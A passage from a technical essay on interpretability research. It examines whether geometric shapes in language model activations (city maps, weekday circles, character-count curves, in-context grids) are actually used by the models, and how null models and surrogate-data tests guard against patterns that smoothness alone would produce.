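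The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the model represents each place as a combination of reference points at several scales, such as a continent, a country and a neighbourhood. Coarse reference points would give a high R² but weak ordering within countries, which is what Barenholtz found. A model could build such a system entirely from associations between words. If the system put Braga near Porto and far from Helsinki, it would be a map in the modest sense that its arrangement matches the world's. The probe scores support a map in this sense, with much more detail between countries than within them. Whether it counts as a "world model" depends on how the language model uses it, which a probe cannot measure.

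### Newer maps

Studies from 2026 report similar geography in other models. One of them, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), describes probes for the latitude and longitude of street intersections in Manhattan. On a random fifth of the intersections, the probes had an R² of 0.988 for both coordinates. The same probes on an untrained network of the same design scored 0.534 and 0.474. An untrained network has learned nothing about Manhattan, so about half of the variance was available from the inputs and from the way the researchers extracted the features. Training added a great deal, but 0.988 should be judged against a baseline of about 0.5.

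*The Culture Within* (2026) compares how Llama, Gemma and Qwen models arrange 75 countries. On average, two countries in the same world region were 72 to 81 per cent as far apart as two countries in different regions. The distances were similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.86, so the arrangement is probably not an accident of one model's training. But all three models were trained on text about the same countries, so this similarity is weak evidence for anything beyond what the text contains, just as two species can have similar genetic maps without having migrated together.

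In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to describe locations in Los Angeles. Some versions received exact coordinates as text, and others received the location through a separate internal representation. Coordinates were easier to decode from all the trained models than from the originals. In GPT-OSS, the activations formed continuous regions on the map only when the location came through the internal representation. Training on coordinates alongside descriptions was therefore not enough to produce an orderly map in that model. However, we would expect continuous regions if the internal representation itself varies smoothly across the city.

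*World Modeling in Transformers* leaves open whether the model uses the decoded coordinates. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct approach with Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model sentences that placed each of 249 British towns a stated distance from a city, and replaced some of the activations with those from a sentence that used the word "near". In the early layers, the replacement had a strong effect at the end of the number, such as at "hundred" in "two hundred miles". De Sabbata and colleagues think it mainly disrupted the processing of the number, so the experiment is better evidence of how the model processes a distance than of whether it uses a map.

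## Can a predictable shape still be one the model uses?

GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, but it can't do calendar arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 right, where guessing would give about 7. On 144 similar prompts about months, it got 10 right, where guessing would give 12. So a model can have a circle without being able to do the task that seems to need one. But some models do depend on a shape that we could have predicted from smooth similarity alone.

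Later layers may or may not use a shape that comes from the statistics of text. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and observe what the model does.

### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a model using such a curve is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025. It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. The model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. This is hard because the model's input doesn't include the length of each token.

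The researchers wrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model was predicting line breaks in the right places. The researchers averaged its second-layer activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone using only the probe might have thought the counts lay on a straight line.

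The study explains the curve's ripples as a solution to a packing problem. The model has to represent 41 characters differently from 42, but giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. Putting all the counts on one straight line would take one dimension, but either neighbouring counts would be too close together or the largest counts would need very long vectors. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without long vectors.

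Ripples appear when we squeeze such a curve into fewer dimensions. Suppose many points on a ring are each similar only to their near neighbours, and we keep five components of equal strength, which are the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. The similarity of two points separated by an angle θ becomes

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This falls from 1 to 0 a fifth of the way round, drops to −0.25 a little past the quarter mark and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. The researchers found the same fall and rise in the similarities between Haiku's character counts. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve.

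We could therefore have predicted much of Haiku's curve without knowing anything about line breaks. Fourier waves explained at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

### How the model compares two counts

Haiku compares the current character count with the line width using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A head gives each earlier token a score, which is the dot product of a vector computed from the current token and a vector computed from the earlier one. The head takes more information from tokens with higher scores. The newline token at the end of a line carries that line's width, represented on a curve similar to the one for character counts.

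A simplified version with a single circle shows how the comparison works. Suppose a count of i characters lies at an angle of φi, and a width of k characters at φk. Their dot product is cos(φ(k − i)), which is highest when the line is exactly full. If the head first rotates the count by φε, the dot product becomes

cos(φ(k − i − ε))

This is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers on a straight line, their product would grow with each of them instead of peaking near the end of the line.

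The researchers found heads whose weights perform this rotation. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together covered the whole range. The model then combines the number of remaining characters with the length of the predicted next word. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91 per cent of the time.

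The symmetry that makes the curve predictable also makes the rotation work. On a curve made of sine and cosine waves, one fixed linear operation can move every count forward by the same amount, which is impossible on a curve with arbitrary bends.

The researchers tested this account in several ways:

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the directions that hold the character count | Predictions get much worse only where a line break comes next |
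| Replace the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, within six dimensions | The model changes its decision about breaking the line |
| Do the same with the number of remaining characters | The probability of a line break changes |
| Insert "@@" into the text | The model often fails to predict the line break |

In the first test, they also removed random sets of the same number of directions for comparison. The most convincing part of the result is that only line-break predictions got worse, because crude damage to the activations would have made other predictions worse too.

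The last test changes the text, so it can't push the activations into a state that no text would produce. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where it makes sense to restart the count. The researchers had noticed that some counting heads respond to this symbol and predicted that it would disrupt the count in other kinds of text. They tried 180 pairs of characters in one prompt, where the probability of a line break was originally 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately, but a few, mostly from computer code, lowered it a lot. These pairs also tended to draw the counting heads away from the previous newline.

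### The same curve in open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters per line, trained a probe at every layer to read the character count, and ran PCA at the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variance in three components |
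|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.868 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.852 | 5 | 95% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.744 | 3 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.724 | 6 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 79% |

The stronger models had smooth curves with the counts in order. But three components captured what took six in Haiku, and the best layer in these models was never one of the first two, where Haiku's curve was already clear.

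The choice of text may explain part of this disagreement. Anthropic varied the line width, but T-Tech used only one. With a single width, the characters so far and the characters remaining always add up to about 150, so a probe trained to predict one can predict the other equally well. Haiku computes the characters remaining in later layers than the characters so far, and the open models may do the same.

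T-Tech also found that the curve turns by an average of 1.8 to 1.9 degrees per character in the plane of the first two components, clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others. The direction has no meaning, because the signs of components are arbitrary. The speed is not very informative either, because a horseshoe made of two equally strong cosine waves turns through 270 degrees from end to end, which is 1.8 degrees per character over 150 characters. Any smooth similarity could therefore produce this rotation, whether or not the model uses it to compare counts.

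The study made no interventions, so it doesn't establish that these models use their curves. The probe read the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, although the smaller model predicted far fewer line breaks. Probe performance is evidently a poor guide to how well a model can use the count.

### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles of days and months in two models that can do some calendar arithmetic. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

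They first found the plane in which the days formed a circle. In a prompt about Monday, they could then replace Monday's point on the circle with Friday's, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model relies on the circle, it should now answer as if the prompt had been about Friday.

They measured success with logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.58, which typically makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. This average doesn't show how often the model's top answer changed. In early layers, changing only the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. With the plane that their sparse autoencoder had found without being told about the task, the difference was 2.01, which corresponds to a probability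 ratio of about 7.

They also moved the point inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which supports their view that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

These results show that the model can use the plane to identify the day in the question, but they don't show that it adds two days by moving around the circle. Seven points on a circle can also serve as seven distinct labels, so the model could look up each label and do the arithmetic some other way.

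### Adding months in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, does the arithmetic. It found that for "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve months.

They first looked for where the calculation happens. At each layer, they searched for a few directions that hold the starting month, meaning that copying them from one prompt into another makes the model answer as if the month had changed. They did the same for the number of months to add and for the answer. At the last token of the prompt, they could replace either input with over 95 per cent accuracy just before the final part of layer 18. Just after it, accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points for the starting month and reached 100 per cent for the answer.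 The same happened for days of the week and hours.

If the model found the answer by moving around the circle of months, that circle should be present at this token in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of starting months at the token for the month, but they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already added the numbers.

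The strongest evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. Copying the answer directions from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, tended to produce 14, and never produced the name of a month. This worked over 60 per cent of the time, including cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers in the addition problem. On a circle of twelve months they would be the same point, so the model can't have been using only that circle.

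The model does use circles for the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 lie at the same point on the circle with period 10, and the other circles help the model tell them apart. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

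In one of their experiments, moving points on these circles changed the answer only when they set the new values at ten times their natural size, which is unusually large. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override other information in the model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day in early layers, before the model copies it to the end of the prompt. The model could use the circle to identify the day and then do the addition with other features. The later circle of answers might also help to turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that step, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

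### Following the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the shape itself matters. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, averaged its activations separately for each answer, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

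Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any day. Distances along the curve correlated with differences between the model's output probabilities at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry is "not merely incidental".

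But the curve is built to pass through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should give those answers along the way. A jagged path through the same points might do nearly as well, and it would be a useful control because it would visit the days in the same order without following the smooth curve. The activations and outputs could also match because they share a cause. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of this work by Goodfire, where much of the team is based, attributes both circles to the training data.

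The result also depends on which layer the intervention changes. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at a steady speed in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between days. They measured how strongly small changes in layer 2 affect layer 28 and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day. In the early layers, the circle therefore seems to work more like seven separate states than a continuous dial.

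### Grids learned from a prompt

Some maps can't come from the training data, because the researchers invent them. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The prompt never described the grid. After enough words, the average activations for the sixteen words formed a grid when plotted on the first two principal components. When words were placed on a ring instead, their average activations formed a ring.

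The model also learned to continue the walk, giving most of its probability to neighbours of the last word. Its accuracy began to rise quickly soon after the activations for neighbouring words had become most alike. Park and colleagues inferred that the model reorganises its activations to match the grid and that this lets it predict the next word.

They also tried the days of the week in a scrambled order. The first two components still showed the usual order, and a ring in the new order appeared in the third and fourth. But the model learned to follow the new order, so the most prominent shape was not the one that matched the task.

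The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation, based on two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activation for the next one. Induction heads use this information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the model predicts "bird" the next time it reads "apple". Every such prediction is a valid step on the grid, and the model doesn't need a map to make it.

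The same copying can produce a map-like plot. Suppose ten words on a ring start with unrelated vectors of equal length, and we add to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors. Relative to the original squared length, a word's similarity is then 1.5 with itself, 1 with its neighbours, 0.25 with words two steps away, and 0 with all others. Because similarity falls with distance, PCA puts the words on a circle in the right order. The first two components capture 60 per cent of the variance after one round of mixing. The blog post applied this mixing to the four-by-four grid, starting with random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and PCA recovered the grid.

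The post then tested the explanation by switching off heads in the model. Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to valid next words.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | – |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% | Still clear |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% | Disrupted |

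In the third row, which is the most informative, the grid survived while accuracy fell by more than half, so having the grid isn't enough for the model to do the task. But the explanation is incomplete, as noted in the post. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. Real heads also transform what they copy instead of just adding one vector to another.

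In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed the three dimensions that held most of the grid, without changing the copying heads. This reduced accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7 per cent. Accuracy was 28 per cent with the 32 strongest copying heads switched off, and 20 per cent with the grid's dimensions removed as well, close to the 18.8 per cent expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how the copying heads help the model, and not just a by-product.

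### Used for one task and not another

A model may also use a map for one task and not for another. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

On similar grids and lines, four open models reliably continued a walk when they could add the next word directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a reply, although the map in their activations was just as good. This fits the copying explanation, because the last word of the walk is no longer the current token when the model has to answer.

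Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40 per cent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the failures. The map that formed during the walk helped little, even though researchers could see it in the activations.

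### Controls of equal size

Ransome's experiment compares removing the three dimensions in which the sixteen words differ most with removing three random dimensions. This is a weak control, because three random dimensions out of 4,096 hold, on average, only 0.07 per cent of the variance in the activations, and removing them barely changes anything. The dimensions in which the words differ most also help to identify each word, and an induction head relies on the identity of the current word even if the model has no map. Accuracy could therefore drop because the map was lost or because the words became harder to tell apart. A fairer control would remove an equal amount of variation among the words in directions that don't hold the grid.

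The same problem arises when researchers push an activation instead of removing part of it. A large enough push in almost any direction can change what a model does, so the control push must be the same size as the one being tested. Testing a direction that should change the output also helps, because otherwise a lack of effect might only mean that the push was too small or that the model had already copied the information elsewhere.

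Gupta and colleagues met both conditions when they tested whether the circle of weekdays also holds the time of day. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday along the circle towards the next or previous day. For comparison, they moved it the same distance in a random direction and in a direction outside the plane of the circle that separates late from early times. Moving it along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour, but moving it along the late–early direction shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model could therefore respond to a change of that size, but it did not use the position between two days on the circle to predict the hour.

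If changing one direction changes the answer in a well-controlled experiment, the model's later layers can respond to that direction at that layer and in that kind of prompt. This doesn't show that they use the whole shape, or that they use it for the calculation it suggests. When Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August, it gets to 14 (8 + 6) and then to February, although its circle of months would be a natural way to do the addition. Finding this took interventions on the addition itself.

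## What should the pattern be compared with?

To judge whether a circle of months or a map of cities is surprising, we need to know what the same analysis would produce without the claimed effect. A null model specifies how the data would look in that case. Researchers draw artificial datasets from it, called surrogate data, analyse them exactly as they analysed the real data, and count how often a surrogate gives a result at least as striking. The choice of null model matters because a genetic map of Europe looks remarkable beside plots of random numbers but ordinary beside plots of other smooth data.

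### What shuffling destroys

The easiest way to make surrogates is to shuffle each column of the table separately, which keeps the column's values but removes the similarity between neighbouring items. On the ring of twelve points, the first two components account for 44 per cent of the variance. In shuffled tables with many features, they would account for about 18 per cent. A test against shuffled tables will therefore reject the null model for any smooth dataset with enough features, whatever made it smooth.

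Tests based on a formula can have the same weakness. Novembre and Stephens applied a method by Patterson and colleagues to their simulated line of demes. The method tests whether each eigenvalue is larger than expected in a sample without population structure. Of 49 possible eigenvalues, 12 were significant at the 5 per cent level, although the simulation contained only uniform migration. Someone who attributed each significant component to a separate migration event would have inferred twelve events that did not happen.

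The number twelve also depends on the amount of data. With enough data, a population of separate groups has one fewer significant component than it has groups. Novembre and Stephens point out that a continuous population resembles a very large number of groups exchanging migrants. Typing more genes in the same 50 individuals would therefore have made more components significant without any change in their history.

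Research on attention had a similar problem. Several laboratories had measured how accurately people detect a faint target at different delays after a cue, and reported that accuracy rises and falls several times a second. They tested for this rhythm by shuffling the delays, which removes slow drifts in accuracy as well as rhythms. In simulations where accuracy followed a random walk with no rhythm, one common version of the test still found a rhythm more than 40 per cent of the time. Four published studies had reported rhythms in 11 of 23 tests, but none of the 11 was significant when compared with autocorrelated noise. However, this stricter test often missed rhythms of realistic size, and a later version that analyses each person separately found rhythms in all four datasets. A null model with autocorrelation helps prevent false positives, but a negative result means little if the test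 could not have detected the effect.

The nuclear physics study *From Neurons to Neutrons* argues that its components are not artifacts, but it didn't fit a null model to check this. It reports that a few components are enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy in predicting binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together. This is useful evidence that the components matter to the network, but smoothness could still have produced them. Binding energy mostly grows steadily with the number of particles in the nucleus, so a few slow waves could also carry most of the information needed to predict it.

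Shuffling is the right comparison when items were assigned to positions at random. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the researchers chose where each word went on the grid. If they drew the placement at random, every other placement was equally likely, and they could compare the model's fit to the real grid with its fit to grids they might have drawn instead. A clearly better fit to the real grid would show that the model had picked up the layout from the prompt. This argument does not apply to maps of real cities, because their positions were not assigned at random.

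### Comparing two smooth maps

Researchers often want to know whether two maps match, such as the genetic maps of people and of their stomach bacteria. A popular method, the Mantel test, correlates the distances between all pairs of items in one dataset with the distances between the same pairs in the other. It then shuffles the items in one dataset many times and recalculates the correlation each time.

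Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a square. A test at the 5 per cent level should find a match in 5 per cent of such pairs. With 50 sites and the strongest autocorrelation they tried, it found a match in 25 to 40 per cent of pairs. With 200 sites, it did so in up to 55 per cent.

They also tried a more realistic case, comparing the true elevation of 196 places in Cameroon with an artificial variable that had the same autocorrelation as infections by the parasitic worm *Loa loa* in that area. The partial Mantel test, which many biologists use because it is supposed to control for geographic distance, wrongly linked the two in 27.5 per cent of simulations. The test subtracts a straight-line relationship with distance, but most of the smooth variation in a real map does not follow a straight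 line, so it remains in the data.

The test fails because shuffling one variable removes its smoothness as well as any link to the other. Two smooth variables often match by chance because each has only a few broad highs and lows. A smooth variable and a rough one rarely do, so the observed match looks more unusual than it is.

Guillot and Rousset's argument also applies to Procrustes analysis, which they do not discuss, because its test also shuffles the items. Wang and colleagues used this method to compare genetic plots with maps, and there the shuffling was valid for testing whether genes vary with place at all. It would not be valid for comparing two genetic plots, since both are smooth, or for comparing two language models. If each model represents neighbouring countries similarly, a test that shuffles the countries will make the models' maps look closely related even if the models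 share nothing else.

Guillot and Rousset suggest several alternatives to shuffling individual places. On a regular grid, researchers can shift one whole map relative to the other. They can also fit a regression that allows nearby places to have similar errors, or adjust an ordinary correlation test for autocorrelation.

### How many independent points are there?

The adjustment replaces the number of observations with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same random error. Suppose we correlate two unrelated series of n points. In the first, points k steps apart have a correlation of r₁ᵏ, and in the second, r₂ᵏ. For long series, the effective sample size is approximately

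n / (1 + 2(r₁r₂ + r₁²r₂² + r₁³r₂³ + …)) = n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

For two series of 100 points, each with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, r₁r₂ is 0.81 and the effective sample size is 100 × 0.19 / 1.81, or about 10.5. A correlation between the series therefore has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with 0.20 for 100 independent points. Using the 0.20 threshold would produce a significant correlation in more than half of all unrelated pairs of such series.

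The formula also explains why more sites made the Mantel test worse. If we measure the same two series twice as often over the same period, the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the square root of 0.9. We have 200 points, but the effective sample size is still 10.5. The ordinary threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.14, so more chance correlations exceed it.

If only one of the series is autocorrelated, r₁r₂ is zero and all 100 points count. This agrees with Guillot and Rousset, who found that the Mantel test can be valid for two variables if at least one of them has no autocorrelation. If neighbouring points within each series have a correlation of 0.99, the effective sample size is about one, so even a strong correlation between the two series is hardly evidence that they are related.

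Climate scientists also need such a correction when they run a separate test at every point on a map. *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999) describes Livezey and Chen's method for working out what share of the points must be significant before the map as a whole is significant. With 1,000 independent points, about 6 per cent would be enough. If the map has only ten independent regions, three of them, or 30 per cent, would have to be significant.

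### Surrogates with the same kernel

A better null model for a map-like plot keeps the similarity between neighbours and removes everything else. We can build one from the covariance kernel:

1. For every pair of items, take half the average squared difference between their features. Average the results over pairs that are about the same distance apart. The graph of these averages against distance is a variogram.
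2. Fit a kernel C(d) so that C(0) − C(d) follows the variogram. Add a separate variance for each item to account for noise.
3. Use the kernel to fill a matrix with the expected similarities at the items' real positions. Draw independent random features from a Gaussian distribution with this covariance.
4. Centre, scale and analyse the artificial table exactly as you did the real one.
5. Repeat this, say, 999 times. Compare the shapes of the components, their shares of the variance and their fit to the true layout with those from the real data.

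If 9 of the 999 surrogates match or beat the real result, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.01.

To draw the features in step 3, a computer factorises the matrix as LLᵀ and multiplies L by a table of independent random numbers. The variogram for the four towns is 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 at distances of one, two and three stages, so C(d) = (3 − d)/6. Apart from its scale, this is the kernel we found earlier by counting the days on which two towns agree.

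The Gaussian features contain no migrations, calendars or geography. Novembre and Stephens simulated such features as well as genetic data, and the same waves appeared. For paths over time, a random walk can serve as the comparison, as it did for neural network parameters.

The surrogates must use the items' real positions. *An illustrative introduction to the domain dependence of spatial principal component patterns* (Lehr and Hohenbrink, 2025) describes how Buell worked out the standard patterns for squares, rectangles and triangles in 1975. Places in real datasets are usually scattered irregularly, and their patterns can look quite different from Buell's. Lehr and Hohenbrink provide two ways to calculate the expected patterns for any set of positions, by simulation or analytically. With real positions, the null model also reproduces distortions caused by sampling. In the simulated survey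 that had no samples from the middle of its habitat, the surrogates would split into two groups just as the data did, so a barrier would not be needed to explain the gap.

Step 4 matters because small differences in centring can change which pattern comes first. In Buell's examples, the first component has the same sign everywhere and is strongest in the middle of the region, while the gradient comes second. This happens when the analyst does not subtract the average over places. On the ring of twelve, that average is the constant wave. If an analyst centred the real table over places but not the surrogates, their first components would differ simply because of the centring.

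When many of the real features vary together, the surrogates should have either fewer columns or columns that are correlated in the same way. For example, an activation may have 4,096 coordinates that behave like a smaller number of independent features. Surrogates with 4,096 independent columns would then be too regular, and ordinary random irregularities in the real plot would look like significant departures. The same problem arises with neighbouring gene variants that people inherit together.

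When two components have nearly equal variance, comparing the plane they span is safer than comparing each component separately. For the months, this means checking whether the surrogates also arrange them in a circle.

### Looking for what the kernel misses

A null model can also help locate an unusual pattern. In *Evaluating EOF modes against a stochastic null hypothesis*, Dommenget (2007) fits a null model to climate data in which disturbances spread equally in all directions. He then looks for the patterns that differ most from the model and proposes treating these, instead of the leading components, as teleconnections. He later applied the same approach to Indian Ocean temperatures from 1950 to 2008.

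The ring of twelve points shows why this can work better than reading the components directly. Suppose points 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other, also have a real link, so that one tends to be high when the other is low. The link adds 0.5 to each point's variance and subtracts 0.5 from their similarity. If we run PCA on the new matrix, the slow wave still makes up 89 per cent of the first component, so the link is easy to overlook.

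Now we fit a kernel by averaging the similarities at each distance, and subtract the fitted matrix from the real one. The leading eigenvector of the difference is high at point 1, low at point 7 and zero elsewhere. The link changes the fitted kernel slightly, but averaging spreads its effect over all six pairs of opposite points, so most of the link remains in the difference.

Time series need a similar comparison. Singular spectrum analysis, a relative of PCA, looks for oscillations by analysing a series together with delayed copies of itself. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith wrote that progress had suffered because the available tests could compare an oscillation with little except white noise, in which each value is independent of the others. They developed a test against coloured noise, which is stronger at some frequencies than at others. This test includes slow drifts in the null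 model, so they no longer count as discoveries.

### When there is only one map

The Gaussian test estimates similarity from many features, so a researcher comparing a single PC map with, for example, a rainfall map needs other surrogates. Most of the methods in the table come from brain imaging and time-series analysis, where such comparisons are common.

| Surrogate | How to make it | Best suited to | Main weakness |
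|---|---|---|---|
| Variogram-matched | Shuffle the values, then smooth and rescale them | One map with any outline | Similarity must fade in the same way everywhere |
| Moran spectral randomisation | Split the map into spatial waves and recombine them at random | Irregular positions | Few distinct surrogates for very smooth maps |
| Phase randomisation | Shift each frequency by a random amount | Evenly spaced series without drift | Joins the end of the series to its start |
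| Rotation | Turn the whole map on a sphere | Data that cover a sphere | Gaps and distorted distances |

BrainSMASH, a program for comparing brain maps, makes variogram-matched surrogates. A variogram is nearly flat when a map's neighbouring values are unrelated and rises with distance when the map is smooth. *Aging and metabolism contribute separately to brain–body health*, which uses BrainSMASH, describes how the program shuffles a map's values, then smooths and rescales them to restore the autocorrelation. The surrogates should have about the same variogram as the original map, with highs and lows in new places.

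Moran spectral randomisation, described in *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny*, computes a set of spatial eigenvectors from the distances between places and uses them to give random maps the spatial structure of the original map. On a ring, these eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. One version of the method measures how strongly each wave contributes to the original map, then keeps those strengths and flips the signs at random. If a single wave accounts for nearly all of the original map, the random maps are close copies of it or of its negative. They match the rainfall map about as well as the original does, apart from the sign, so the test has little chance of detecting a real link.

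*BrainSpace*, another program for brain maps, recommends rotation when the data cover most of a sphere and Moran randomisation otherwise. When a test includes several components, it advises randomising the variable they are compared with, because surrogates of the components may no longer be independent of one another.

Rotating a sphere preserves the distances between points on it. In *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) simulated unrelated smooth maps on a sphere, and the spin test gave 5 per cent false positives however smooth the maps were. But the brain's surface is folded, and researchers must project it onto a sphere before rotating it. When the maps were simulated on the folded surface, smoother maps gave more false positives. Discarding the 77.5 per cent of rotations that distorted distances most brought the rate back to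 about 5 per cent. Bazinet and colleagues warn that this may not work in other situations and can make real links harder to detect.

On a world map, a random rotation moves most cities into an ocean, where there are no data to compare them with. Rotation also cannot test whether the months form a circle, because moving every month forward by three places gives an equally good circle.

Phase randomisation splits a series into waves, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts its peaks by a random amount. *Learning in brain-computer interface control evidenced by joint decomposition* (2019) applies it to recordings from many channels, shifting the waves of a given frequency by the same random amount in every channel. This preserves the correlations between channels, so PCA gives the same variance shares for the randomised recordings as for the real ones. The randomised recordings therefore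 cannot be used to test whether the first few components hold an unusual amount of variance, though they can be used to test whether a component rises at an unusual time.

### Signals that drift

All of these methods work less well when a signal drifts over the whole recording. Harris's *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* takes its title from the statistician Udny Yule's 1926 phrase for cases such as the correlation between death rates and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Harris simulated ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials and was unrelated to the animal's simulated behaviour. He tried to predict two kinds of behaviour from this activity, one that switched between two states in blocks of trials and one that drifted like the neurons.

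The table shows how often each method found a relationship that was not there.

| Method | Behaviour in blocks | Drifting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Testing on randomly chosen trials | 100% | 100% |
| Testing on a continuous run of trials | 54% | 92% |
| Testing only on later trials | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Holding out trials did not solve the problem, because a chance match between two slow drifts can extend into the held-out trials. Testing on randomly chosen trials was the worst choice, since nearly every test trial had a training trial just before or after it. A probe trained on randomly chosen cities benefits in the same way from training cities that are close to the test cities.

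Phase randomisation also gave far too many false positives. It treats a series as a loop, so the last value of each surrogate is always close to the first. A drifting signal often ends far from where it began, and the method represents this jump with fast waves, then scatters them over the whole recording. The surrogates are therefore rougher than the original and predict behaviour less well, which makes the real prediction look better than it should. A circular shift, which moves the end of a recording to its beginning, creates a similar jump inside the surrogate.

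The linear shift avoids the jump by discarding some data. It takes the middle part of the behaviour and compares how well it is predicted by neural activity from the same trials and by activity from up to 19 trials earlier or later. The strict form of the test detects a relationship only if the matching trials predict behaviour better than any of the 38 shifted versions do. When Harris added a real relationship, the test detected it in every simulation with blocks and in 89 per cent of those with drifting behaviour. The test is valid only if at least one of the two series is stationary, which means that repeated experiments would show no consistent trend from beginning to end.

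Harris recommends designing the experiment so that none of this is necessary. If a computer chooses the blocks at random, researchers can generate many other sequences it might have chosen and check whether neural activity predicts the real one best. If they cannot control the behaviour, they can record several sessions and check whether the activity in each session predicts the behaviour in that session better than the behaviour in others. Researchers who study language models can often use the first approach, because they write the prompts and can randomise the order of the items.

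### What a fitted kernel leaves open

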